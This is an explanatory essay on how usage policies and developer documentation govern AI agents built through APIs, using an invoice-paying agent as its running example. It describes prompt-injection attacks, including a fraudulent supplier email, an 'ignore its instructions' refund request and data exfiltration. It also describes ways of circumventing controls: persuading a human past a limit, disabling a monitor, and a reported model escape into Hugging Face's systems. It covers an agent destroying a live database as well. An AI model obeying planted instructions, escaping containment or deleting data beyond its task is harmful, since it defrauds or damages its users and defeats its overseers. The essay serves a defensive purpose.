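# Usage policies and integration guidance as safeguards for AI agents built through an API

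## Who controls an agent built through an API

In an AI agent, a model chooses actions, software carries them out and returns the results to the model, and this repeats until the task ends. The company that makes an agent often did not train its model. Model developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its replies. A customer who connects a model to its own software and tools is a builder, and the result is a third-party agent. The end user is the person or organisation the finished agent works for.

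Model developers do not run third-party agents, so they govern them mainly through usage policies and integration guidance. A usage policy binds customers by contract and sets out what they may use the models for, and on what conditions. Integration guidance is documentation and sample code showing how to connect a model to tools safely. Both leave much of the safety work to the builder, such as isolating the agent from sensitive systems and having a person approve its riskier actions. Whether this arrangement is sensible depends partly on who can see what an agent is doing and who can stop it, which changes from one step of the agent's operation to the next.

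### The agent loop

In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, an agent consists of a model, the tools it can use, and instructions. It runs in a loop until it meets an exit condition. The harness is the software that runs the loop, keeps the history and applies permissions.

Take a small furniture importer whose suppliers send their invoices by email. It buys an agent from a company that makes bookkeeping software. The agent reads the suppliers' emails, updates the accounts and pays the invoices. The bookkeeping company is the builder and the importer is the end user. (If the importer wrote the agent itself, it would be both.)

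A run starts when the harness sends the model a request containing the task, the bookkeeping company's instructions and a list of available tools: one to read the inbox, one to edit the ledger and one to make payments. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The call has no effect until the harness executes it, for example by fetching the morning's emails. The harness then adds the result to the history and sends the full history back to the model, which proposes the next call. The loop ends when the model replies without proposing a call, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

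Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for builders whose agents operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard, describes the same structure. Claude, Anthropic's model, proposes each click, and the builder's application performs it and returns a screenshot or a line of text. Claude never connects to the desktop directly. Anthropic's sample code stops after ten rounds by default, mostly to prevent an unexpected bill for the builder.

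| Step | Who can see it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness sends the task | The builder and the developer, whose servers receive the full request | The builder, by not sending it; the developer, by refusing the request |
| The model returns a tool call | The developer and the builder; the end user only if the builder displays it | The developer, by training the model to decline or by blocking the reply; the builder, by discarding the call |
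| The harness executes the call | The builder and the outside service, such as a bank | The builder; the bank; the end user, if the builder has provided an approval step or a stop button |
| The result goes back to the model | The builder; the developer, but only what the harness reports | The builder, by ending the run; the developer, by refusing to continue |

The model's developer can see the action a model proposes, such as a payment of $4,800, but takes no part in executing it. Afterwards, the developer sees only what the harness sends back, which may be very little. For most desktop actions, Anthropic accepts a short text such as "OK" as the result, and such an exchange doesn't show whether a bookkeeper looked at the payment first. The developer can withhold the model's next reply, but it can't reverse the payment.

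It also has fewer chances to intervene than there are actions, because Claude can return several actions in one reply. One reply might include opening the payment form, typing the amount and pressing "send". A single check per reply would come too early or too late, so Anthropic tells builders who want a person to confirm important actions to place the check before each action.

Model developers examine many of the requests they receive, though not all. OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' November 2026 report *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. But the requests come with little context. A payment to an unfamiliar account could be fraudulent or could be going to a new supplier, and the importer's bookkeeper is far better placed than the developer to tell which.

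### Prompt injection and the two usual defences

Anyone who knows the importer's email address can put text in front of the invoice agent's model. A fraudster could pose as a real supplier and write that the bank details have changed and that the agent should pay the outstanding balance to the new account today. The harness fetches the email and passes it to the model along with everything else. If the model treats the request as an instruction and proposes the payment, the attack has worked. Planting text in material an agent reads so that it follows someone else's instructions is called prompt injection.

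Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds on web pages or in images, even when they conflict with the builder's instructions. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells an agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender, and it places several filters between that message and the refund tool. The attacker in that example types to the agent directly, whereas the fraudulent supplier needs no access to the agent.

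Two defences recur in the guidance, sandboxes and human review. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. For the importer, it might contain the mailbox, the ledger and a payment function that works only for suppliers already on file, with no access to the open web. Human review means that a person checks a proposed action before it takes effect. The bookkeeper sees the payee, account number and amount, then approves or declines the payment. The two defences cover different failures. The restricted payment function would block a payment to the fraudster's new account but would allow a tenfold overpayment to a genuine supplier, which an attentive bookkeeper would probably catch.

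Both defences belong to the execution step, so the builder of a third-party agent has to install them. The developer can recommend them or require them by contract.

With a first-party agent, the developer also writes the harness, sets the defaults and often runs the environment. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes one example, always-on agents called "dots". Each dot has its own computer and a protected workspace. Users can add their own rules, and OpenAI puts a separate check between the dot's decision and the action. If the importer gave its invoices to a dot, OpenAI could watch the execution step and interrupt it, but the importer would still choose which accounts to connect. Some developers host the environment for agents that builders design, which is an intermediate case.

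### A rule, a piece of advice and a control

A developer that wants a person to approve the invoice agent's payments can use three methods, which differ greatly in what happens if the builder does nothing.

The developer can require by contract that the bookkeeping company include a review step. Leaving it out is a breach, but the agent will still pay invoices without review, and the breach has consequences only if the developer learns of it.

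OpenAI advises builders to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can then trigger a pause. The payment tool would be risky by all four criteria. But this is only advice, and a builder who skips the exercise does not appear to have broken any promise.

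An API provider can instead build a technical control, meaning software that blocks or halts an action whatever the builder intended. Anthropic's API has a small one, though it matters little for safety. If a harness fails to return a result for any action in a batch, Anthropic rejects the next request with an error. Anthropic can enforce this because the request shows that a result is missing. The request doesn't show whether human approval is missing, so on the same documentation page Anthropic only advises builders who have chosen to require approval on where to put the check.

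The boundaries between these safeguards are not always clear. Anthropic tells builders to inform end users of the risks and obtain their consent before enabling computer use in a product. This is worded as a requirement but appears in the documentation, so its legal force depends on how the contract treats the documentation. A technical control can also be optional. Anthropic automatically scans what the computer tools return for signs of prompt injection, but builders can ask to have the scan turned off, for instance when no person is in the loop. Turning it off in that case leaves no person to notice a planted instruction that the scan would have caught.

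Builders have their own technical controls, which probably matter most for the invoice agent. A list of approved payees written into the harness applies to every payment and does not depend on the model's judgement.

### OpenAI's 2023 division of responsibilities

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023), an early statement of this scheme, distinguishes three parties. The model developer trains the model and so broadly sets its capabilities and behaviour. The system deployer (called the builder above) writes the standing instructions, connects the model to tools and provides the interface. The user starts a particular run and gives it a goal.

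Shavit and colleagues gave deployers and users so much responsibility partly for technical reasons. They wrote that a developer could not guarantee how its model would behave in someone else's system, and that the deployer would often know the domain better than the developer or even the user. The deployer or the user should therefore assess whether the agent suits the task. This is difficult because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. One early deployer split a troubleshooting agent's work into information gathering, calculation and reasoning, and tested each separately. Shavit and colleagues suggested that deployers might start with high-risk actions, such as financial transactions, when testing every subtask is too difficult.

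The paper recommends requiring the user's explicit approval for actions like large, irreversible payments, and makes the deployer responsible for ensuring that the user understands what they are approving. It also recognizes that a user who must approve many decisions has to make each one quickly and ends up approving them without proper review. It assigns sandboxing and network controls mainly to the deployer, but warns that the sandboxes available at the time might not contain very capable agents. A hard-coded ban can also fail, since an agent may persuade a person to do what its own tools won't allow. For example, an invoice agent with a payment limit could email the bookkeeper and ask for a transfer above that limit.

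The developer was responsible largely for default behaviour, such as training the model to assume that users would rather it didn't spend their money. The deployer or the user was responsible for automatic monitoring, in which a second AI system reviews the agent's actions. Shavit and colleagues noted that using the same model as the monitor could double the computing cost of running the agent, and that deployers competing on price might cut back on monitoring. They offered no solution to this problem, which is serious for any scheme that leaves monitoring to builders.

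The paper stated that its taxonomy did not prescribe who is responsible for what. A doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more of the responsibility than someone using the same agent as a consumer app, where more might fall on the app's maker. Roles can also overlap. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI trained the model and ran the infrastructure that connected it to tools, while another company wrote the instructions and the interface, so the two shared the role of deployer. The paper left the division of duties between them outside its scope.

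Shavit and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of assigning responsibility with an agent that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have kept control of purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human buyer, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues hold that at least one person or legal entity must be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they make no strong recommendation about which one.

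This scheme does not cover the importer's fraudulent email. The authors stated that their practices did not include protecting agents from hijacking, which they expected to be a significant challenge. They mentioned prompt injection mainly as a way to disable the monitor along with the agent.

OpenAI still divides responsibility along similar lines. In its October 2026 policy proposal, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company urges governments to require developers, deployers, users and inference providers (the services that host and run models) each to secure the systems they control. Under this principle, the builder of a third-party agent is responsible for securing its harness.

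### Customers' agents in the safety frameworks

The three developers also publish safety frameworks that describe how they test models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they apply. The scope of these frameworks is much too narrow to include standards for customers' agents, which they could in principle have set.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic expects the last of these to apply in the near term mostly to AI used inside major AI companies, and later perhaps to governments, rather than to agents in general. It says it deals with other concerns through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.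 A separate compliance framework, described on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, adds cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic also tests its models for misuse that the Usage Policy covers, including fraud committed by the customer, whereas the importer is a victim of fraud.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise covers severe risks from model capabilities and leaves other risks to Google's wider responsibility practices. When Google tests a model, it tries to add the kind of software and computing power that others will probably add when building on it, so that the tests measure the systems likely to result. This helps judge how dangerous a model could become in someone's hands, but the framework sets no standard for how a builder should confine an ordinary agent.

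OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, draws the clearest line. It is about severe harm, for which OpenAI's benchmark is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An invoice payment stolen by an agent is several orders of magnitude too small, even though OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would count as theft if a human did it. The framework's section on allocating responsibility for risk management names only two OpenAI companies.

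Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its older Preparedness Framework. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was not monitoring it. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model to reach that level. The existing version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also focuses on capabilities that create new risks of severe harm.

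The broader monitoring that followed the breach covers customers' agents, at least their traffic through the API. It might well catch an agent that starts attacking other companies' computers, but it is much less likely to catch a plausible payment to the wrong account. The bookkeeping company still decides whether a person sees that payment before it goes out, subject to the terms it accepted and guided by any documentation it read.

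## What usage policies forbid and require

Usage policies contain two kinds of rule. Most ban certain purposes, such as writing malware, tracking people without their consent or defrauding anyone. The rest govern how a system must run, even when the customer's purpose is legitimate. They cover matters such as who checks the system's output, whom the customer must tell that AI was involved, and how someone can stop a machine.

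Bans on certain purposes barely restrict the company that built the importer's invoice agent, because the company wants to get invoices paid. Only a rule about how the agent is operated could require the company to have a bookkeeper check payments before they reach the bank.

### Bans on purposes

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. It opens with 15 sections of prohibitions that bind every user, on subjects ranging from weapons to election interference. Several concern work that agents do well. Customers may not search for vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation, build tools that break into many systems at once, or run networks of fake accounts. Some of these bans depend on permission rather than technique, so a security tester may use Claude to attack a company's network only if the company has agreed to it.

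The new section on deceptive campaigns brings together bans that were already spread across other sections. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company combined them after finding state media outlets and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites.

Anthropic's help-centre article *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples under four headings: surveillance, harmful content, abuse at scale and unauthorised access to systems. Customers may not use an agent to manipulate online polls, flood a crisis helpline, or build web pages that imitate real ones. Nearly every example describes deliberate misuse by a person. The article has no examples about reading untrusted email safely or about when an agent should stop and ask. Anthropic introduced the article in *Usage policy update* (2025), which describes the examples as a supplement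 to the policy rather than a replacement for it.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban many of the same purposes in fewer words and do not mention agents. The two companies' lists differ in places, which matters to a builder who switches models. OpenAI bans political campaigning outright, while Anthropic now bans only deceptive or disruptive forms of it. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate, whereas OpenAI may approve law enforcement uses if the customer asks first.

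### Responsibility for an agent's actions

Anthropic's policy has two sentences about agents near the end. Under the first, agentic uses must comply with the policy. Under the second, users are responsible for ensuring that the "agents they build or deploy" comply, including in what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. The second sentence is new since the September 2025 version, which had the first and a pointer to the help-centre examples, according to the text preserved by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

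In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, Cornelißen (2026) concludes that a builder can't excuse itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. That seems right, and it was probably never much of an excuse, since the builder chose the tools and wrote the software that executed the calls, and Anthropic describes most of the November changes as clarifications.

It is less clear which company is responsible for the invoice agent. Anthropic defines a "user" as anyone who submits inputs to its services, including businesses on the API, customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, and the end users of products that include Claude. So the bookkeeping company and the importer are both users. The bookkeeping company built the agent, and the importer arguably deployed it by connecting its own mailbox and bank account. Anthropic doesn't define "deploy" or say how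 two users of the same agent should share responsibility, so the two companies would have to settle that in their contract.

The new sentence requires a builder to make sure that its agent complies with the policy, but Anthropic leaves it to the builder whether to test the agent, restrict its permissions or monitor it. The sentence applies only to what the rest of the policy already covers. If an agent makes an expensive mistake that no other rule covers, the builder has not breached this one either.

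### Review by a qualified person

Anthropic's main operating requirements apply to what it calls High-risk AI Recommendations, which cover 11 areas: legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. Finance, for example, includes personalised advice on particular investments and advice to an individual about their own taxes. Employment includes ranking job applicants, setting shifts or pay, and evaluating a worker's performance.

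In these areas a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer needs the authority to change the recommendation, enough training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer stays responsible for whether the result is accurate and appropriate. The individual concerned must also be told that AI was involved, although the customer doesn't have to name Claude.

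If an agent reads 300 job applications, ranks them and emails the rejections, the review has to come before the harness executes the call that sends those emails. Anthropic does not say how long a reviewer should spend or how many cases one person can take at once, so the requirement depends largely on how "meaningfully" is interpreted. A recruiter who approves all 300 rejections with one click has hardly reviewed them meaningfully, but the policy sets no minimum, which leaves room for the hurried approvals that Shavit and colleagues warned about.

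Anthropic exempts from the list general information, internal drafts and research that are not the final recommendation, and carrying out a decision that a person has already made. It also exempts applying a fixed formula where the model makes no judgement about the individual, and business operations that don't involve advice or decisions about a specific individual.

Paying a supplier's invoice is a business operation of this sort, so Anthropic does not require anyone to review the importer's payments. If the bookkeeping company added a feature that told the importer's owner what she could deduct on her personal tax return, a qualified person would have to review that advice before she saw it, because it is advice to an individual about her own taxes. A suggested deduction of $300 therefore needs human review even though a payment of $48,000 does not. This difference makes sense if the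 aim is to protect individuals from bad advice and unfair decisions, as Anthropic says it is, but it is a poor measure of how much damage an agent can do.

A separate rule, which applies in any area, requires consumer-facing chatbots and agents that communicate directly with external users to make clear that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. It is debatable whether this covers an invoice agent that writes to suppliers, since a supplier is not a consumer. Either way, the agent could not sign its emails as "Maria in accounts", because Anthropic also bans misleading people about whether they are dealing with a human.

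### Stop controls and limits for machines

The November policy goes into much more engineering detail when Claude controls hardware. Its hardware requirements apply when equipment acts on Claude's output without human approval and can move through space that people share, apply force that could injure someone, control hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems, or run industrial processes.

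A qualified individual must then be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce any safety limits, such as a maximum speed, temperature or dose.

If a warehouse robot should never move faster than half a metre per second, writing this limit into the model's instructions would not be enough, because the model might make a mistake or follow a planted instruction. A motor controller that caps the speed would satisfy the rule, whatever command Claude sends. A list of approved payees in the invoice agent's harness works the same way, but Anthropic does not require such a safeguard for software.

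Nobody has to approve each of the robot's movements. These requirements do not apply if a qualified person reviews the commands before the robot executes them, so a builder can choose between reviewing commands beforehand and being able to stop the robot while it runs. Anthropic also exempts equipment that only monitors, laboratory automation that handles harmless materials inside enclosed instruments, and household devices that operate within the manufacturer's limits and could at worst cause discomfort or inconvenience.

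Anthropic's policy also says that builders "should" assess what could go wrong, including through prompt injection or manipulation, before connecting Claude to hardware. Everywhere else, the policy mentions prompt injection only as something customers must not do to Claude.

### How Anthropic's rules changed after 2024

| | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | External-facing agents must disclose that they are AI | Agentic uses must comply with the policy; examples in the help centre | Users are also responsible for the actions of agents they build or deploy |
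| Where human review applies | Advice to consumers or the public; decisions about an individual | Advice or decisions directly affecting individuals or consumers | Advice to an individual or decisions about one, in 11 areas |
| Reviewer | A qualified professional in the field | A qualified professional in the field | A person with relevant training or experience, licensed where the law requires it |
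| Machines | No specific controls | No specific controls | Stop control, safe state and limits independent of the model |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) listed seven high-risk categories. For uses other than direct advice, recommendations and subjective decisions, it "strongly encouraged" human review but did not require it. The current policy has dropped that encouragement and contains nothing about review for agents outside the 11 areas it lists.

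In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the high-risk requirements applied only when the model's output was consumer-facing, and not to dealings between businesses. But the clause, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, covered advice and decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers". Software that ranks job applicants, for example, seems to need review under the clause because the ranking directly affects the applicant, but not under the announcement, because one business sells the software to another and the applicant never sees the output.

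The November version makes clear that review is required. Its employment list includes ranking and rejecting candidates, and it drops the "consumer-facing" condition. Whether the requirements apply now depends on whether Claude's output advises or decides about an individual, no matter who bought the product. Dealings between businesses that do neither are still outside the requirements, so the change doesn't affect the invoice agent.

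Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the new high-risk list omits automatically generated content published for outside readers, which was on the old list. An agent can now write and publish news stories without an editor, provided it doesn't deceive anyone or break another rule. The definition of a reviewer is also slightly looser, since long experience can now replace professional status if the law doesn't require a licence.

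### OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions

OpenAI's main rule about operation bars customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. An earlier version of its *Usage policies*, from October 2025, referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new text also covers moving money, submitting forms and anything else that would "materially affect" a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. Its 12 examples of sensitive areas include employment, medicine, insurance, and financial activities and credit.

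OpenAI presents this as a clarification, but the new wording suits agents much better. An agent that files a form or moves money has taken an action, even if nobody would say it decided anything.

OpenAI's rule is broader than Anthropic's because its list of areas is open-ended and a transaction can qualify even if nobody has made a judgement about an individual. It is also vaguer, because it doesn't say who may act as reviewer, whether the reviewer must be able to change the outcome, or whether the review must come first. A builder might argue that checking a sample of transactions once a week counts as human review. OpenAI does require a licensed professional to be appropriately involved when a tool gives tailored advice of a kind that needs a licence. It doesn't generally require builders to tell people that AI contributed to a decision about them, and it doesn't require a stop control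 for machines.

OpenAI places a similar duty on people who use its own agents. *Using Operator in line with our policies* tells users of ChatGPT agent not to make automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement.

OpenAI's changelog shows that until October 2022 developers had to submit an application and wait for approval. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. It now requires prior approval again from companies that give others direct access to its models, but not for products that only use a model for their own features. The bookkeeping company can therefore launch its agent without telling OpenAI whether a person approves the payments, which a reviewer could have asked in early 2022.

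### A payment to a fraudster

Suppose the fraudulent email succeeds and the invoice agent sends $4,800 to the new account. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid what the fraudster did, but he never agreed to either company's policy and has no access for them to revoke.

Whether the bookkeeping company broke Anthropic's rules depends on how literally one reads them. One of the help-centre examples bans using agents to engage in "unauthorized, illegal, or fraudulent financial transactions", and nobody at the importer authorised a payment to that account. Read literally, the agent made an unauthorised transaction and its builder is responsible. But the company did not set out to defraud anyone, and its customer is the victim. The example also mentions brokerage and investment advice, which suggests that Anthropic was thinking of people who run unlawful financial businesses. That reading is more natural,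 and under it the company broke no rule. Under either reading, Anthropic's policy did not require the company to have payments reviewed.

OpenAI's policy gives the builder more warning, because a payment is a transaction and "financial activities" is one of the listed areas. If losing $4,800 would materially affect the importer, the bookkeeping company needed a human reviewer and was in breach as soon as it automated such payments, whether or not a fraudster ever wrote. But OpenAI does not define "materially", and its rule protects "a person", which may or may not include a limited company. A cautious builder would still add the review step, but another could reasonably argue that the policy doesn't require it.

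### A deleted database

An online shop asks a coding agent to clear out old test data. The agent also has the password to the live database. It mistakes the live data for test data and deletes the shop's orders.

The builder has probably broken no rule, because Anthropic's bans on interfering with computer systems mostly depend on a lack of authorisation, and the shop gave the agent this access. If the shop had lost the same orders because the agent used a password that nobody meant it to use, or gave itself extra privileges, the ban on unauthorised access would apply. The builder would have to answer for those actions even though nobody intended them.

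The high-risk requirements don't apply to an agent that could wipe out a company's records but controls no hardware and makes no recommendations about individuals. Anthropic's policy requires a stop control for a robot arm that could break someone's wrist, but not for this agent.

OpenAI bans use of its services for "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". I expect most readers to take this as a ban on deliberate harm, and this builder intended none. Using a service *for* destruction normally means intending it, and OpenAI's examples, malicious cyber activity and attempts to infringe intellectual property, are things people do on purpose. The rule has no exception for accidents, so a stricter reading could cover the agent's destruction of the data in the shop's database, but the builder would learn only afterwards that it was in breach. The rule contains nothing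 about backups, read-only access or a confirmation before deleting.

### A benefit granted without review

A public agency uses an agent to decide applications for housing support. One applicant gets everything she asked for, and no official looks at the case.

Public benefits are on Anthropic's high-risk list, but the policy makes an exception for decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual. Where the law permits, an agent does not need human review to grant or continue a public benefit, pay an insurance claim, or approve care that a clinician has ordered. So the agency has not breached the review requirement, but it should still tell the applicant that AI was involved, because the exception covers only the review.

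If the agent had awarded her 80% of the amount, or attached a condition, a qualified person would have had to review the decision first, because Anthropic says that partial and conditional approvals are not wholly favourable. In this case, a builder can tell from the policy beforehand to let full approvals through and send everything else to an official. The harness can apply that rule automatically by comparing the award with the claim. If it fails to, the agency is most likely the party in breach, since it uses the recommendation to decide the case, but the company that built the agent is also a user and may share the blame.

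The exception has a weakness, because a mistaken grant is favourable to the applicant at first but may leave her in trouble if the agency later discovers the error and asks for the money back. Taxpayers also have an interest in the decision, which a rule designed to protect individuals does not cover.

OpenAI's policy makes no exception for favorable decisions. Access to essential government services is on its list of areas that require human review, so approving the application without that review would most likely breach the policy. The same process could therefore comply with Anthropic's policy but breach OpenAI's, unless the agency had negotiated separate terms. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners.

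### Precautions that neither policy requires

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy requires a builder to run an agent in a sandbox. Neither has a general rule that an agent should get only the permissions its task needs, that someone should keep a log of its actions, or that the builder should test it against prompt injection. A builder can give an agent a company's bank login with no spending limit and no stop button, and still comply with Anthropic's policy if the agent only pays suppliers. OpenAI's policy would require human review of some of those payments, but no technical limit on any of them. These precautions appear mostly in the documentation, as advice.

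There is a reasonable case for leaving technical requirements such as sandboxing out of usage policies. A usage policy covers everyone from students to hospitals, and a compulsory sandbox would serve no purpose for an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Good practice also changes quickly, while Anthropic revises its policy about once a year.

But Anthropic's rules for machines show that a policy can match a precaution to what a system can do. A policy could require, for instance, that an agent able to move money have a payment limit the model can't override. The difficulty of checking doesn't explain why hardware gets stricter treatment either, since Anthropic can't see a robot's speed controller any better than a payee list in a harness. The most likely reason is that physical injury is worse than losing money or data, and usually harder to undo. That is a good reason to begin with hardware,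 but a software agent that empties a payroll account the day before payday can also do serious harm.

Cornelißen observes that once the policy states a rule explicitly, a customer or a company's own lawyers can hold the product team to it. An omission can be just as useful to a company defending itself. If the importer asks why nobody checked its payments, the bookkeeping company can point to the exclusion for business operations and correctly say that Anthropic never required a check.

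## What the documentation tells builders to do

Builders must look in the documentation for the precautions that usage policies leave out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a guide to computer use, in which an agent operates a browser or desktop through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic and OpenAI also have more general pages on agent security. The three companies recommend similar measures but differ in how firmly they word them and in what their sample code does.

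Many of these measures assume that some attacks will succeed, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why. The most effective injections now resemble the tricks con artists play on people. Filters that sort incoming text into safe and malicious usually miss them, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. In one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, which worked in half of the tests, an ordinary-looking email about a restructuring told the recipient's AI assistant that it had authority to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system".

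OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer caps the refunds. OpenAI advises builders to ask what controls an employer would place on a person in the agent's position, and to place the same controls on the agent.

### Isolation and limited permissions

An agent that runs directly on a company's server can usually reach everything its account can. A container restricts this access by giving the agent its own view of the files, running programs and network. The container still shares the server's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let malicious code out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw there doesn't directly expose the server. Either one limits the damage if an agent deletes the wrong files or runs a malicious program from an attachment.

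Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide to running its coding agent and agents built with the same software kit, includes a sample container with no external network connection. The container can't change its own system files, may use at most 2 GB of memory and 100 processes, and loses its temporary files when it stops. gVisor, which provides stronger isolation by intercepting a program's requests to the kernel, barely slows pure computation but can make some file-heavy work 10 to 200 times slower.

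A container does little to protect anything the builder puts inside it. OpenAI tells builders not to give the container their personal files, their credentials or access to the software that controls other containers. It also tells them to start the agent's browser with no environment variables, since programs often keep passwords there. And it warns that two common shortcuts, a Node.js feature called "vm" and a restricted version of Python, are not security boundaries.

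Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. This helps even when an attacker has completely fooled the model, because the harness has no tool for the harmful action. In one of OpenAI's samples, an agent fills in a form for a visitor's badge. It can read the page, type in one field and click one button, and the harness rejects any name except "Mira". Real tasks usually need broader permissions. The invoice agent needs to read the importer's inbox but not delete from it, and to add ledger entries but probably not change a supplier's bank details.

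### Network limits and passwords

A network allowlist names the sites an agent may reach. Typically the sandbox sends all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that blocks any destination not on the list. This reduces the malicious content that reaches the agent and makes it harder to send stolen data out. Google's *Computer use* describes a blocklist of prohibited sites as a good starting point and an allowlist as more secure.

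Anthropic warns that an allowlist does not control what the agent sends to the permitted sites. In OpenAI's example, an email with false content leads an agent to find the user's bank statements and share them with the attacker. An allowlist would stop the agent from uploading the statements to the attacker's website, but not from emailing them if sending email is part of its job. The proxy in Anthropic's lightweight sandbox also accepts the site name that a program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so code inside the sandbox may be able to disguise where it is connecting. A proxy that decrypts and inspects all traffic prevents this, but it takes more work to set up.

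The same proxy can keep passwords away from the model. The agent sends a request without a password, and the proxy adds the password before forwarding it. A planted instruction then can't make the agent reveal the password, because the agent never had it. Anthropic recommends this arrangement, but VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reported that in most deployments the credentials still pass through the agent. Even with the arrangement in place, the agent can still make any payment from the importer's bank account that the proxy will forward.

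Anthropic's advice on passwords is inconsistent. In its computer-use guide, Anthropic lists withholding login details among its precautions, but also suggests that builders put the username and password in the prompt if Claude has to log in somewhere. It warns that working in applications with a login increases the risk from prompt injection. A builder could instead log in before the run and hand over the open session. That would protect the password, but the agent could still do anything the session allows.

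### Confirmation before consequential actions

OpenAI has the most detailed rules on when an agent should ask a person, with three levels:

- **The user takes over.** This applies to the last step of changing a password and to getting past a browser's safety warnings.
- **The agent asks immediately before acting.** Examples are deleting data, sending messages, installing software and confirming financial transactions.
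- **Permission in the original request is enough.** Examples are logging in to a site the user asked to visit, uploading files and renaming them.

OpenAI tells builders to let the agent do the safe work first and ask for approval only when it reaches the risky step. A person who approves "pay this month's invoices" at the start has not seen any account numbers. With sensitive data, the agent has to ask before typing it into a form, because OpenAI counts typing it as sending it. A web page can record text before anyone presses "submit".

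Anthropic also tells builders to have the harness run the check before each action, since a single reply from Claude can contain every step of a payment. OpenAI likewise tells builders to stop a batch before the first action that needs approval. This is harder when the model writes a script instead of proposing clicks, because one script can perform many actions. OpenAI recommends scripts for its GPT-6 Astra model, so builders who follow that advice have to put the checks inside the functions that the script calls.

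An approval can also go out of date within seconds. In OpenAI's sample for a parcel-pickup page, the harness checks that a proposed click falls on the permitted button, then checks again just before clicking, because the page may have changed. A click is only a pair of screen coordinates, so if an advertisement loads and pushes the page down, a click meant for "Cancel" may land on "Pay now".

A builder can enforce confirmation in code or instruct the model to request it. Google supplies a long sample instruction that tells the model to stop before purchases, messages, logins and other listed actions. This is easy to add, but it leaves the decision about when to ask to the same model that the attacker is trying to fool. OpenAI says such instructions complement software controls but do not replace them. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how a builder using the company's agent-building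 kit can mark a tool for cancelling orders as needing approval. The run then pauses whenever the model calls that tool, regardless of how the model has assessed the cancellation.

### Testing, logs and informing end users

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that builders test their products by attacking them, including with prompt injections. This reduces failures they didn't foresee, such as a payment tool accepting a negative amount. OpenAI's tutorial *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) shows how to send test attacks through the same filters as ordinary requests and score the filters on precision and recall.

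Suppose 10 of 1,000 emails are fraudulent, and a filter flags 30, including 8 of the fraudulent ones. Its recall, the share of fraudulent emails it caught, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged emails that were fraudulent, is about 27%. Two fraudulent emails reach the model, and someone has to look through 22 harmless ones. A builder who makes the filter stricter will usually catch more fraud but also get more false alarms.

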